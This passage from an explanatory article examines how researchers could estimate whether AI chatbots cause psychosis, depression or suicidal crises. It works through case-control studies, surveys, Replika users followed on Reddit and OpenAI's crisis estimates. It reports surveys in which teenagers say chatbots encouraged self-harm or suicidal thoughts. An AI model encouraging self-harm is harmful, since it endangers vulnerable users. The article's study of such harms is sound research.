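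This makes genetic confounding less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the score captures only a small part of the inherited risk. In a much larger British sample, people without psychosis who had high schizophrenia scores were slightly more likely to have used cannabis daily. Most of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for genes associated with cannabis addiction. Other researchers have used genetic variants as a stand-in for cannabis use, because illness can't change a person's genes, but their results conflict. Austin-Zimmerman and colleagues cite a commentary by Nathan Gillespie and Kenneth Kendler, who argue that the association could be partly causal, with shared genes and reverse causation explaining the rest. In that case the true attributable fraction would be above zero but below the published one.

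Austin-Zimmerman and colleagues also found no sign that the odds ratio for cannabis changed with genetic risk. As in the worked example at the start, a constant odds ratio means more extra cases among people whose risk was already high.

*Adverse effects of heavy cannabis use* cites an analysis in which cannabis users with psychosis had fallen ill about three years earlier on average than patients who had never used it. If cannabis brought their illness forward, the attributable fraction would depend on the length of follow-up. The same would be true for chatbots if they brought illness forward.

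### The same study for chatbots

A chatbot version would need the same interview for everyone, with the questions about AI mixed with others on sleep, drugs, work and social life, so that nobody could tell what the researchers suspected. Hiding this would be harder than it was with cannabis, because many families have read about AI psychosis and some patients have delusions about AI. Some of the questions already exist. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models a patient uses, how often, for what purpose, and with what effect on work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* adds questions about attachment to the chatbot and effects on the patient's sense of reality. Doctors would use such questions to help individual patients, so researchers would have to add questions about dates and hours of use.

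Most importantly, interviewers would establish when the first symptoms appeared, with help from relatives and medical records, and then ask about AI use before then. Since early symptoms lasted 18 months on average in the south London records, interviewers might have to ask a patient in late 2026 about a model from early 2025 or earlier.

Researchers studying chatbots would have an advantage over those who studied cannabis, because many chatbot users could download a dated record of every conversation. Blood, urine and hair tests can't show what someone smoked over several years, so Di Forti and colleagues had to rely on participants' memories. Chat logs from both cases and controls would show how many hours they spent, which model they used, and whether odd ideas came before or after the heavy use. Some people would refuse to share their logs and others would have deleted them, so the researchers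 would need to check whether those people differed from the rest.

The study would also have to be large. Suppose 5% of controls had been heavy users before the relevant date. If heavy use tripled the odds of psychosis, the study would need about 180 cases and 180 controls for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If heavy use raised the odds by half, it would need about 1,700 of each, nearly twice as many patients as Di Forti and colleagues had. With that smaller effect, about 7.3% of cases would have been heavy users, and the population attributable fraction would be only 2.4%. If chatbots prevented more cases than they caused, heavy users would be less common among cases than controls, and the odds ratio would fall below 1.

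To find out whether people in a first episode are especially vulnerable, researchers would have to ask the same questions of people with an established illness, including some who had recently relapsed and some who had stayed well. They could then compare the odds ratios for a relapse and a first episode.

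## A survey of 20,847 American adults

In a population survey, everyone answers the same questions about AI and mental health, including people who never use AI. Unlike in a case-control study, researchers don't recruit participants according to whether they are ill. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed online answers from 20,847 adults across the United States, collected in April and May 2025.

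The participants had joined commercial survey panels and opted in to a general opinion survey, so they were not a random sample. The researchers set quotas in each state for age, gender, race and ethnicity, then weighted the answers to match census figures. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, but it can't correct the result if depressed people who use AI are more willing to take online surveys than depressed people who don't use it.

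Participants reported how often they used "artificial intelligence (AI)" and whether they used it for personal purposes, work or school. Just over half had never used it, and 10.3% used it at least once a day. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression.

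Of the daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race, ethnicity and type of area, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). The difference in average scores was small. People who used AI once a day scored about 1.1 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored about 0.9 points higher. Harmful exposures usually do more damage at higher doses. That pattern doesn't appear in these figures, but the margins of error are too wide to rule it out.

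Heavy social media use doesn't explain the link, since it was unrelated to AI use in this sample and adjusting for it changed little. Personal use of AI was associated with higher depression scores, while use for work or school showed no clear link. This could happen if intimate conversations with a chatbot made people depressed, but also if depressed people went looking for someone to talk to. "Personal use" also covers much more than intimate conversations, including asking for a recipe.

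The link differed by age. Daily users aged 45 to 64 had 1.54 times the odds of at least moderate depression, and those aged 25 to 44 had 1.32 times the odds. There was no clear link among people under 25 or over 64, but those groups included only 214 and 155 daily users. The published summary describes the link as stronger "particularly among younger users", but the odds ratio was highest in middle age. Age is also a crude proxy for vulnerability. The researchers did not adjust for earlier psychiatric diagnoses or compare people with and without them.

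### From odds to cases

If we treat the odds ratio of 1.29 as a risk ratio, the attributable fraction among daily users is 0.29/1.29, or about 22%. Daily users made up 12.5% of the people with at least moderate depression, so the population attributable fraction would be about 3%.

Both figures are arithmetically too high, because an odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common. Before adjustment, the risks of 32.0% and 25.9% give a risk ratio of 1.24 but an odds ratio of 1.35. The risk ratio is approximately OR/(1 − P₀ + P₀ × OR), where OR is the odds ratio and P₀ is the risk among the unexposed. With an OR of 1.29 and a P₀ of 25.9%, the risk ratio is 1.20. The attributable fraction then falls to 17% among daily users and 2% among all cases.

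Even the corrected fractions are meaningful only if AI use caused the depression. If depression led people to use AI, and AI didn't affect their mood, taking it away would prevent none of the 688 cases among daily users. If AI made them slightly less depressed, taking it away would add cases. Perlis and colleagues write that their results are "equally consistent" with depression leading to greater AI use. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty because it accounts only for chance.

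### An assistant that does nothing

Confounding can produce a much larger ratio than 1.29. In this invented example, the assistant has no effect on anyone. People with early symptoms of an illness have a 3% risk of a crisis in the next year, and everyone else has a 0.5% risk. Early symptoms affect 40% of heavy users but only 10% of light users, because people who feel unwell sleep badly and want someone to talk to at night.

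| | Heavy users | Crises | Light users | Crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With early symptoms | 4,000 | 120 (3%) | 1,000 | 30 (3%) |
| Without early symptoms | 6,000 | 30 (0.5%) | 9,000 | 45 (0.5%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 150 (1.5%) | 10,000 | 75 (0.75%) |

The assistant caused no crises, and comparing heavy and light users within each row gives a risk ratio of exactly 1. A researcher who ignored the rows would find a crude risk ratio of 2.0 and an apparent attributable fraction of 50%, and might report that the assistant caused 75 crises.

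The researcher can make that comparison only if they know who had early symptoms. If a questionnaire identified half of those people, adjusting for its results would lower the ratio only to 1.36, leaving a false attributable fraction of 26%. The specialist service in south London missed 92.3% of people heading for psychosis. If the researcher relied on a service that missed the same share of people with early symptoms, the ratio would still be 1.87. A study that adjusts for mental health can therefore still be badly confounded.

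Confounding can also hide harm. In the American survey, 34.2% of daily users had a household income of at least $100,000, compared with 18.3% of other respondents. Richer people tend to be less depressed, so a comparison that ignored income could make AI look safer than it is.

### Young adults at risk of psychosis

Buck and Maheux's survey of young adults gives real figures for how vulnerability differs between heavy and light users. Of the 113 people who used generative AI several times a day, 53 (47%) had high scores for psychosis risk, compared with 188 of the 732 less frequent users (26%). If we put those shares into the invented example and keep its risks of 3% and 0.5%, heavy users would have 1.46 times the risk of light users even if AI had no effect on that risk.

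High scorers were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but they were more likely to have a personal relationship with it. Of the high scorers, 46.5% saw AI as a therapist and 50.6% as a friend, compared with 22.0% and 28.9% of low scorers. Psychosis risk was more strongly correlated with using AI for emotional support than with using it to learn or to automate tasks.

Between 13.3% and 30.7% of high scorers agreed with each of the survey's 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. For example, 17.0% agreed that "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me", compared with 3.1% of low scorers. The most popular statement was that AI systems are an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which someone could believe without being unwell. The comparison is also partly circular, because a generally suspicious person will tend both to score high on a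 psychosis questionnaire and to be suspicious of AI.

The survey shows that vulnerable people use AI differently, but not whether AI affects them differently. To test that, researchers would have to compare the later health of heavy and light users within each risk group. Scores on the screening questionnaire can't substitute for later health, because a high score only raises the chance that a clinician would find someone to be at risk, and most people with high scores never become psychotic.

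### When a chatbot encourages self-harm

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of bad experiences with chatbots, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

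It isn't clear whether these are percentages of chatbot users or of all the teenagers surveyed. The university's announcement says in one place that 47.1% of users had at least one of the bad experiences, and in another that 47.1% of all the teenagers did. Only 60.2% had ever used a chatbot, so 47.1% of all the teenagers would be 78% of users.

The 14.7% figure measures how many teenagers remember a chatbot encouraging self-harm, which is alarming, but it doesn't measure how many were harmed as a result. Some of them may have ignored the message, and others may have been harming themselves before they opened the app.

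A useful study would use chat logs to identify teenagers who brought up self-harm with a chatbot and were encouraged to do it, then follow what happened to them. It should compare them with similar teenagers who also brought it up but received a better reply, rather than with all other teenagers, because those who raise the subject with a chatbot are already at higher risk.

The survey's results on differences by vulnerability are puzzling. Thirteen-year-olds reported more encouragement of self-harm and suicidal thoughts than older teenagers. Boys and heterosexual teenagers were more likely to report many of the bad experiences, although girls and LGBTQ+ teenagers generally have higher rates of suicidal thoughts. Boys may use chatbots differently, or some may have given joke answers, a known problem in surveys of teenagers. The announcement doesn't break down the results by earlier mental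 health, which is the comparison needed here.

### Following people for a year

Each of these surveys questioned people once. A few studies have followed people over time, which can show whether distress or AI use came first.

Some evidence suggests that distress precedes dependence on AI. In a 2024 study of Chinese adolescents by Huang, Lai and colleagues, depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that the desires for escape and for company accounted for the link. This is reverse causation, at least for dependence on the AI of that time.

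Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots felt more emotionally isolated four months later, and people who felt isolated later used chatbots more, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. But the study measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not clearly predict feeling disconnected. It is hard to know which result to trust, because a single question can pick up a passing mood and a broad measure may change too slowly to show an effect in four months.

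The full title of *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being". The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no direct link with later well-being, only an indirect one through use at follow-up. The researchers measured use at follow-up at the same time as well-being, so unhappy people may have been using the chatbot more. The link was also tiny. When the direct and indirect links are combined, well-being was about 0.06 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in how intensively people used chatbots. The 63% of the original group who did not complete the second survey may have fared better or worse than those who did.

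There is some evidence that outcomes for users of companion chatbots differ by vulnerability. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI. But people with few friends who need support are likely to be unhappy anyway, so this finding can't support a stronger claim than the headline's "may worsen."

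*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) seems to contradict the Chinese result. The study followed 114 adults for a year and found that mental health and loneliness at the start did not reliably predict problematic use, which is use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with their life. People's motives for using AI did predict it, especially when they later used AI to manage their feelings. With only 114 people, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect of earlier mental illness. The finding about motives is also partly circular, because the scale counts turning to AI to relieve bad feelings as a sign of problematic use.

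### The cohort nobody has recruited

A cohort study follows a group of people over time to see who comes to harm. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no such study of how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or whether they seek help. The researchers, who work at the American text-message support service Crisis Text Line, propose closely following young users, including some at high risk, such as patients leaving a psychiatric ward.

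Ideally, such a study would enrol people before they became heavy users. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who already used Character.AI, so they would have missed anyone who had been harmed and stopped. Researchers would now struggle to find many young people who have never tried AI, since 89% of Buck and Maheux's sample had. But only 13% of those who had tried it used it several times a day, so researchers could still recruit plenty of light users. Old social media posts, such as those of Replika users on Reddit, can also provide some record of people's mood before they started using a chatbot.

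The researchers should measure vulnerability at enrolment, including current symptoms, past diagnoses, family history, sleep, drug use and loneliness. Anything they first measure after heavy use has begun might be a result of that use.

Researchers also need to record what people use the assistant for, not only how long they use it. Zuromski and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. Participants could download and share their own transcripts, which burdens them, or researchers could run a public model through their own interface and save every conversation automatically. The second option captures more, but people may not talk to a researcher's app as they would to their usual chatbot.

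Several times a day, participants would answer a few questions on their phones about their mood, any suicidal thoughts, and whom they had turned to for support. If someone slept badly on Tuesday, talked to a chatbot for four hours that night and felt suicidal on Wednesday, the answers would record the order of those events, which a yearly survey would miss.

Zuromski and colleagues want researchers to count treatment as an outcome too, because a comforting chatbot might delay a visit to a doctor. It might also prompt one, so the chatbot's users would have more diagnoses without being sicker. Hospital records would help researchers follow participants who stop answering. Researchers also have to step in if they learn that a teenager is suicidal, which may change the outcome they are trying to measure.

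The study would have to be large. In the invented population at the start, heavy use raises the yearly risk from 2% to 3% for vulnerable people and from 0.1% to 0.15% for everyone else. If a fifth of participants became heavy users, a one-year study would need about 11,000 vulnerable people, or about 230,000 other people, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Recruiting only vulnerable people would therefore require far fewer participants, but comparing the effect in the two groups would require both. Zuromski and colleagues also want to know whether the effect depends on the platform, how severe a person's symptoms are, and whether parents know about the chatbot.

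### Imitating a trial

Researchers can get a wrong answer even from a large cohort if they start counting at the wrong moment. Target trial emulation, which the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins developed, is a way to avoid this. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, then copy each part of it as closely as possible with data on what people chose to do. The trial can be one that no ethics committee would approve, such as assigning vulnerable teenagers to two hours a night with a chatbot.

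| Part of the plan | Imaginary trial | Copy in the cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Light users aged 16 to 25 who have never been psychotic | The same, according to interviews and logs |
| What they do | At least two hours of personal conversation a day, or under 30 minutes | The same two patterns, according to logs |
| Who does which | A lottery decides | Participants choose, and researchers adjust for earlier differences |
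| When counting starts | The day of the lottery | The week some participants become heavy users, with those who stay light users counted from the same week |
| Outcome | A first psychosis or a suicide attempt within a year | The same, according to interviews and hospital records |

The choice of starting point can bias the results. Suppose researchers define a heavy user as anyone who spends 300 hours with an assistant during the year. A woman who goes into hospital in February after 100 hours would count as a light user. People would have to stay well long enough to reach 300 hours, so heavy use would look safer than it is. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

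Hormone treatment after the menopause is a well-known example of what can go wrong. Observational studies suggested that it protected women from heart disease, but a large randomised trial found no such protection. Hernán and colleagues later reanalysed one of the observational studies as a target trial, following women from when they started hormones, and got results much closer to the trial's. The original analysis had included many women who had already taken hormones for years without trouble.

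A target trial still can't remove confounding that nobody measured, such as early symptoms that no interview detected.

### Symptoms that are both cause and effect

Adjusting for early symptoms gave the right answer in the table because the symptoms came before the heavy use. In another invented example, nobody has symptoms at enrolment. Over the next few months, 40% of heavy users develop them but only 10% of light users do, and the assistant causes the difference. The table would contain the same numbers, but the assistant would have doubled the risk of a crisis, and the attributable fraction of 50% would be correct. A researcher who adjusted for symptoms would get a ratio of 1 and wrongly conclude that the assistant was harmless.

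Telling these two situations apart requires knowing whether the symptoms came before or after the heavy use, which the survey numbers don't show. The cohort study therefore has to measure vulnerability first.

Symptoms can come both before and after chatbot use. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer who was lonely in her marriage and began talking to a chatbot for comfort. She felt better at first, but over several months her use rose to hours a day, often late at night, while she slept less and spoke less to her husband. She eventually became psychotic and believed he was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. Her loneliness was a reason for using the chatbot and may also have been a result of using it.

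Ignoring loneliness that changes in this way leaves confounding in the estimate, but adjusting for it in the ordinary way may remove part of the harm researchers are looking for. One solution is to weight participants by how unusual their behaviour was, given their history up to that point. Suppose that in a given month 80% of lonely people use an assistant heavily and 20% don't. Each lonely heavy user gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each lonely light user gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. After weighting, the two groups are the same size. The researchers do the same for people who aren't lonely, so that loneliness no longer predicts heavy use, and repeat this every month. They can then compare heavy and light users without adjusting for any loneliness that came later.

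This weighting works only if the researchers have measured the important reasons why people use an assistant. It also fails if every very lonely participant uses one heavily, because there would be no very lonely light users to give extra weight to.

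## Replika users followed on Reddit

Nobody has recruited that cohort, but many chatbot users have left a dated record of their moods on Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms in forums on particular subjects. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used these posts to follow users of Replika, an app launched in 2017 that offers a chatbot as a friend, mentor or romantic partner.

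The researchers began with 47,923 posts by 10,643 people in the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025. They counted anyone who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" as an active user, which left 3,451 people. Each person's start date was the day they first posted or commented in a Replika forum. The researchers then collected everything each person wrote on Reddit in the year before that date and the year after.

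They did the same for three comparison groups: 13,383 people from forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 13,016 from forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and 10,055 from forums about films and cute animals who had not posted about AI assistants. The last group had no natural start date, so the researchers gave each person an arbitrary one, with the dates spread out like those of the Replika users.

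Classifiers trained on forums about loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicide then estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed each of these. Word lists measured the tone of words associated with grief and how much people wrote about themselves and others.

### Matching people, then comparing changes

People who want a virtual friend are probably lonelier to begin with than people who own an Alexa. Yuan and colleagues used two techniques to deal with such differences.

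One method was stratified propensity score matching. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone belongs to the exposed group, given what the researchers know about them beforehand. The score used how often people had posted in the first year, which words they used, and how often they already sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal. The researchers sorted people into strata with similar scores and compared Replika users only with others in the same stratum. The score reduces hundreds of characteristics to one number, but matching on it can balance only those characteristics. After matching, 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users remained.

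The other technique was difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one always being gloomier, and anything that affects both equally, such as a pandemic. The table applies both techniques to invented figures for lonely posts per 1,000.

| Propensity score | Group | People | Year before | Year after | Change |
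|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Replika users | 100 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Low | Comparison group | 900 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| High | Replika users | 300 | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| High | Comparison group | 100 | 40 | 46 | +6 |

Comparing the groups in the second year alone gives 40.5 lonely posts per 1,000 among Replika users and 15.4 in the comparison group, a gap of 25.1. But the Replika users' figure had risen by only 8 and the comparison group's by 2.4, so the difference in differences is 5.6. Comparing people within each stratum gives a difference in differences of 0 in the low stratum and 4 in the high one. Three-quarters of the Replika users are in the high stratum, so the average effect on them is 3.

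That answer is correct only if, without the app, the Replika users would have changed as much as their matches did. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. Suppose the 300 high-scoring Replika users were about to have a bad year, and their scores would have risen by 12 without the app. Then the app made them less lonely than they would have been, and the calculation has the wrong sign.

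### What changed in their language

The first version of the paper gave results for two of the comparison groups. The percentages show how much more each measure rose among Replika users than among their matches.

| Language measured | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with people who posted about no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +105.9% | +63.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +28.3% | +37.7% |
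| Depression | −4.8% (not significant) | +15.0% |
| Anxiety | −20.3% | +9.6% (not significant) |
| Grief, pleasantness of tone | +15.8% | +6.5% |
| Grief, emotional intensity | +17.7% | +7.7% |
| Focus on people | +13.5% | +12.9% |

Yuan and colleagues later added users of general chatbots as a comparison group. Relative to that group, Replika users' depression language rose by 6.36%. (The paper's text says 3.05%, but that is the test statistic from the same row of the table.) The abstract of the conference version of *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* reports increases in language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, and also in expression of grief and focus on other people.

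The grief result may be partly good news. A higher pleasantness score means that people used grief-related words with a more positive tone, and Yuan and colleagues think Replika may have helped users express and work through difficult feelings. But when they ran a day-by-day regression comparing Replika users with people who had not posted about any assistant, neither grief measure rose significantly.

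The percentages also make the changes sound larger than they would seem to someone reading the posts. In the same kind of regression, the share of posts expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.95 percentage points relative to voice-assistant users and by 0.61 points relative to people who posted about no assistant, which is less than one extra post in a hundred in each case.

The 106% figure for loneliness comes almost entirely from the comparison group. Replika users' loneliness scores hardly moved, with an average change of 0.03, while voice-assistant users' scores fell by 0.47. This would still be evidence of harm if Replika users would otherwise have become less lonely too. But matching can produce the same pattern by itself. Voice-assistant users who look as lonely as Replika users are probably unusual for their group, and some will have been matched because they had an unusually lonely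 year. Their scores tend to return towards their usual level the next year, which is known as regression to the mean. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that, for this reason, matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. Regression to the mean can't explain all the results here, because voice-assistant users' depression and anxiety scores went up.

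### The first post is not the first use

The start date is when someone first wrote about Replika, which may be long after they began to use it. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase a post from someone who had enjoyed a Replika's company for the past year. If that was the person's first post about Replika, they were already using the app throughout the "before" year. Any effect that appeared soon after they installed it would then fall in the "before" data, and the comparison would tend to miss it.

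A crisis could also lead someone both to start using Replika and to post about it. Several of the people Yuan and colleagues interviewed had turned to a companion when they were lonely or bereaved, including one who had lost his partner. If someone's relationship ends in May and they install Replika and join the forum in June, their posts will be sadder in the second year whatever effect the app has. The people with arbitrary start dates were no more likely than usual to be in crisis on those dates. Matching on the previous year's posts would not help if the crisis had only just begun, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such life events.

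In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning after an Italian regulator objected that children could reach sexual content, and many users felt that a partner had rejected them. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, counted 12,793 posts in Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 a day after it, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Yuan and colleagues took their users from a period that includes these two months, so some users' first posts may well have been protests or pleas for help.

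The classifiers do detect this sort of event. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used similar classifiers to study 19 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew a companion chatbot. On average, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts initially rose by 11.5%, though the 95% interval ran from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%. The rise was larger when the change took away something the relationship depended on. This is also a harm, but it comes from losing a companion, so taking Replika away from everybody would cause more of it.

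### What a classifier can hear

Yuan and colleagues note that their language measures are not diagnoses. Their classifiers were correct about 90% of the time on test data, but when what they look for is rare, most of the posts they flag can still be false alarms. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts express suicidal thoughts, a classifier that correctly labels 90% of the posts that do and 90% of those that don't will flag 90 of the 100. It will also flag 990 of the other 9,900, so 92% of the flagged posts will be false alarms.

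False alarms would cancel out in the comparison if they were equally common before and after the start date, but they may not be, because the subject of the posts changes. By definition, nobody had posted in a Replika forum before their start date. If later posts from Replika forums stayed in the data, someone who wrote "I was so lonely until I met her" would add to the loneliness score while describing the opposite. A sentence about what "she" said last night would also count towards the focus on people, whether she was a friend or a Replika. Scoring only posts from other forums would avoid most of this problem.

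Users' willingness to talk about their feelings may also change. Some of the people interviewed said Replika gave them a safe place to practise putting feelings into words. If they then became more open on Reddit, their posts would sound more distressed even if they felt the same or better.

Yuan and colleagues also expect people who post about Replika to be more engaged than most users, and note that Reddit users tend to be young and male. The phrase "my Replika" narrows the group further, since somebody who deleted the app after a week is unlikely to have used the phrase. The results therefore describe people who became attached enough to say so in public, and can't be used to estimate a rate for the app's millions of users.

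### What the researchers checked

Yuan and colleagues confirmed that the arbitrary start dates had nearly the same distribution as the real ones, and they examined how well matching had balanced the groups. They checked for parallel trends only by eye, plotting a smoothed curve for each measure over the year before the start date, and saw no systematic divergence between the groups.

This makes a long, slow decline among the Replika users less likely. But smoothing can hide a bad fortnight just before the first post, which is when a crisis would show up. A stricter check would estimate the gap between the groups for each week before the start date. Even that could not show what would have happened afterwards, so it would miss a crisis that began on the day of the first post.

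The paper says that the study "cannot establish a true causality". Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls it one of the first causal, long-term examinations of its kind, but adds that it gives no definitive answer on whether relying on AI for emotional support helps or harms. The more cautious statements are more accurate. The study is good evidence that, after joining the forums, some attached Replika users write about distress differently from similar people, but it is weak evidence about why.

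Better data would fix several of these problems. Replika records when each account opened and how long its owner spends talking. If users agreed to share those records along with their Reddit history, researchers could use the real start date and see whether distress rose before or after heavy use. A short questionnaire about mood would show whether the classifiers were measuring illness or conversation topics. The reported effects are averages over all the matched users. Researchers could also calculate them separately for people who already sounded depressed in the first year, to test whether Replika affects vulnerable people differently.

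### Thirty students who said Replika stopped them

An older survey seems to point the other way. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that it had "almost certainly" been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" at least once.

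The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Replika then ran partly on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and partly on scripts, some written by clinical psychologists. It referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Among respondents, 43% scored as severely or very severely lonely. Of the thirty, 23% described feelings of depression, compared with 6% of the others, so at least some of the thirty were vulnerable by the usual signs.

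The sample probably favoured good experiences. Maples and colleagues emailed a random selection of app users, but responses could come only from people who were still alive, still read Replika's messages and were willing to spend 40 to 60 minutes on a questionnaire. Students who had deleted the app in the first month were not eligible. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* reports that Replika invited users to "an amazing study" and later used the results to promote the app. 404 Media also found users who blamed Replika for their crises. On the other hand, the 3% could be too low, because the researchers did not ask about suicide directly and some students may not have mentioned a similar experience.

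Maples and colleagues warn that, because of selection bias, their positive findings need further study before anyone draws conclusions. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, omits this warning when it cites their figure as 3% "of Replika users" in a passage on how chatbots perform in the real world.

### Testimony has no baseline in either direction

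The thirty students know what they felt and what Replika wrote to them, but not what they would have done without it. Some might have phoned a friend, fallen asleep or found that the urge passed. They were surely at higher risk than most students, but probably not all of them would have attempted suicide.

Testimony of harm has the same weakness. When a mother says her son would be alive if he hadn't used a chatbot, or a student says she would be dead if she hadn't used one, each is comparing what happened with something nobody saw. Either may be right, but their certainty doesn't prove it.

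A survey of current users can't include anyone who died, so it overrepresents benefit, while lawsuits and incident databases overrepresent harm. Weighing the survey's thirty rescues against a list of deaths from those other sources would mean comparing two groups of unknown size from different populations and periods.

The survey also doesn't contradict the Reddit study, because Yuan and colleagues estimated an average effect. A small group could have benefited greatly while everyone else got slightly worse.

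An invented example shows how little testimony reveals about the net effect. Suppose 1,000 vulnerable people use a companion app, and 40 of them would have attempted suicide this year without it. Thirty users say the app stopped them from making an attempt, and ten others make an attempt and blame the app. If all thirty are right and all ten are wrong, the app prevented 30 attempts and there were 10 in total. If all thirty are wrong and all ten are right, the app caused 10 attempts and there were 50 in total. A good count of attempts would distinguish these two cases, but it would have to be compared with the 40 expected without the app to show whether the app did more good than harm. That figure has to come from similar people who did not use the app, and the surest way to get a similar group is to assign people at random to use a companion chatbot or not.

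## OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI can search ChatGPT conversations directly instead of relying, as the Reddit study did, on people who write about a chatbot in public. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives initial estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
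|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened) | 0.03% (potentially heightened) |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares of users into numbers of people. Based on 800 million weekly users, it counted 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with a strong attachment to the chatbot. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. If the shares were the same at the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI had by September 2026, the numbers would be 50% higher. But OpenAI has changed its models and safeguards since the original estimates, so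 the shares may well have changed too.

The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of messages includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the share of users includes only explicit ones, so dividing one by the other would not show how often a suicidal user writes about suicide.

### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of each kind of crisis, and an automated system flags conversations that seem to fit them. The company did not publish the system's error rates, and it did not say which weeks it had examined or whether it had corrected its estimates for errors.

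OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. It expects its estimates to change as its methods improve, and says future figures may not be comparable with these. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update that helps ChatGPT notice subtle signs of risk that build up over time. If the counting system also became better at noticing these signs, the published shares would rise even if users were no more distressed than before.

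Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were undesirable, two raters would agree half the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. That is about as good as the agreement on delusions between the raters of the Human Line reports. However, the clinicians judged the replies, not whether the user was in crisis, so their agreement doesn't show how reliable the 0.07% and 0.15% estimates are.

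OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common in its target areas since August 2025, but it did not say how common they were in ordinary use. The new model met the standard 91% of the time on a set of conversations about suicide, but OpenAI chose them for their difficulty and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. The 9% failure rate therefore can't be applied to the 1.2 million suicidal users a week to estimate how many receive a bad reply. Knowing how many do would be more useful than knowing how many users are in crisis, because ChatGPT produces the bad replies but may have nothing to do with the crisis.

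### When half the alarms are false

OpenAI acknowledges that its system raises some false alarms. Like the classifiers in the Reddit study, it looks for something rare, so many of its flags can be false even if it is much more accurate than those classifiers. In a hypothetical example, 0.1% of a million users are in crisis in a given week, and the system flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity).

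| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
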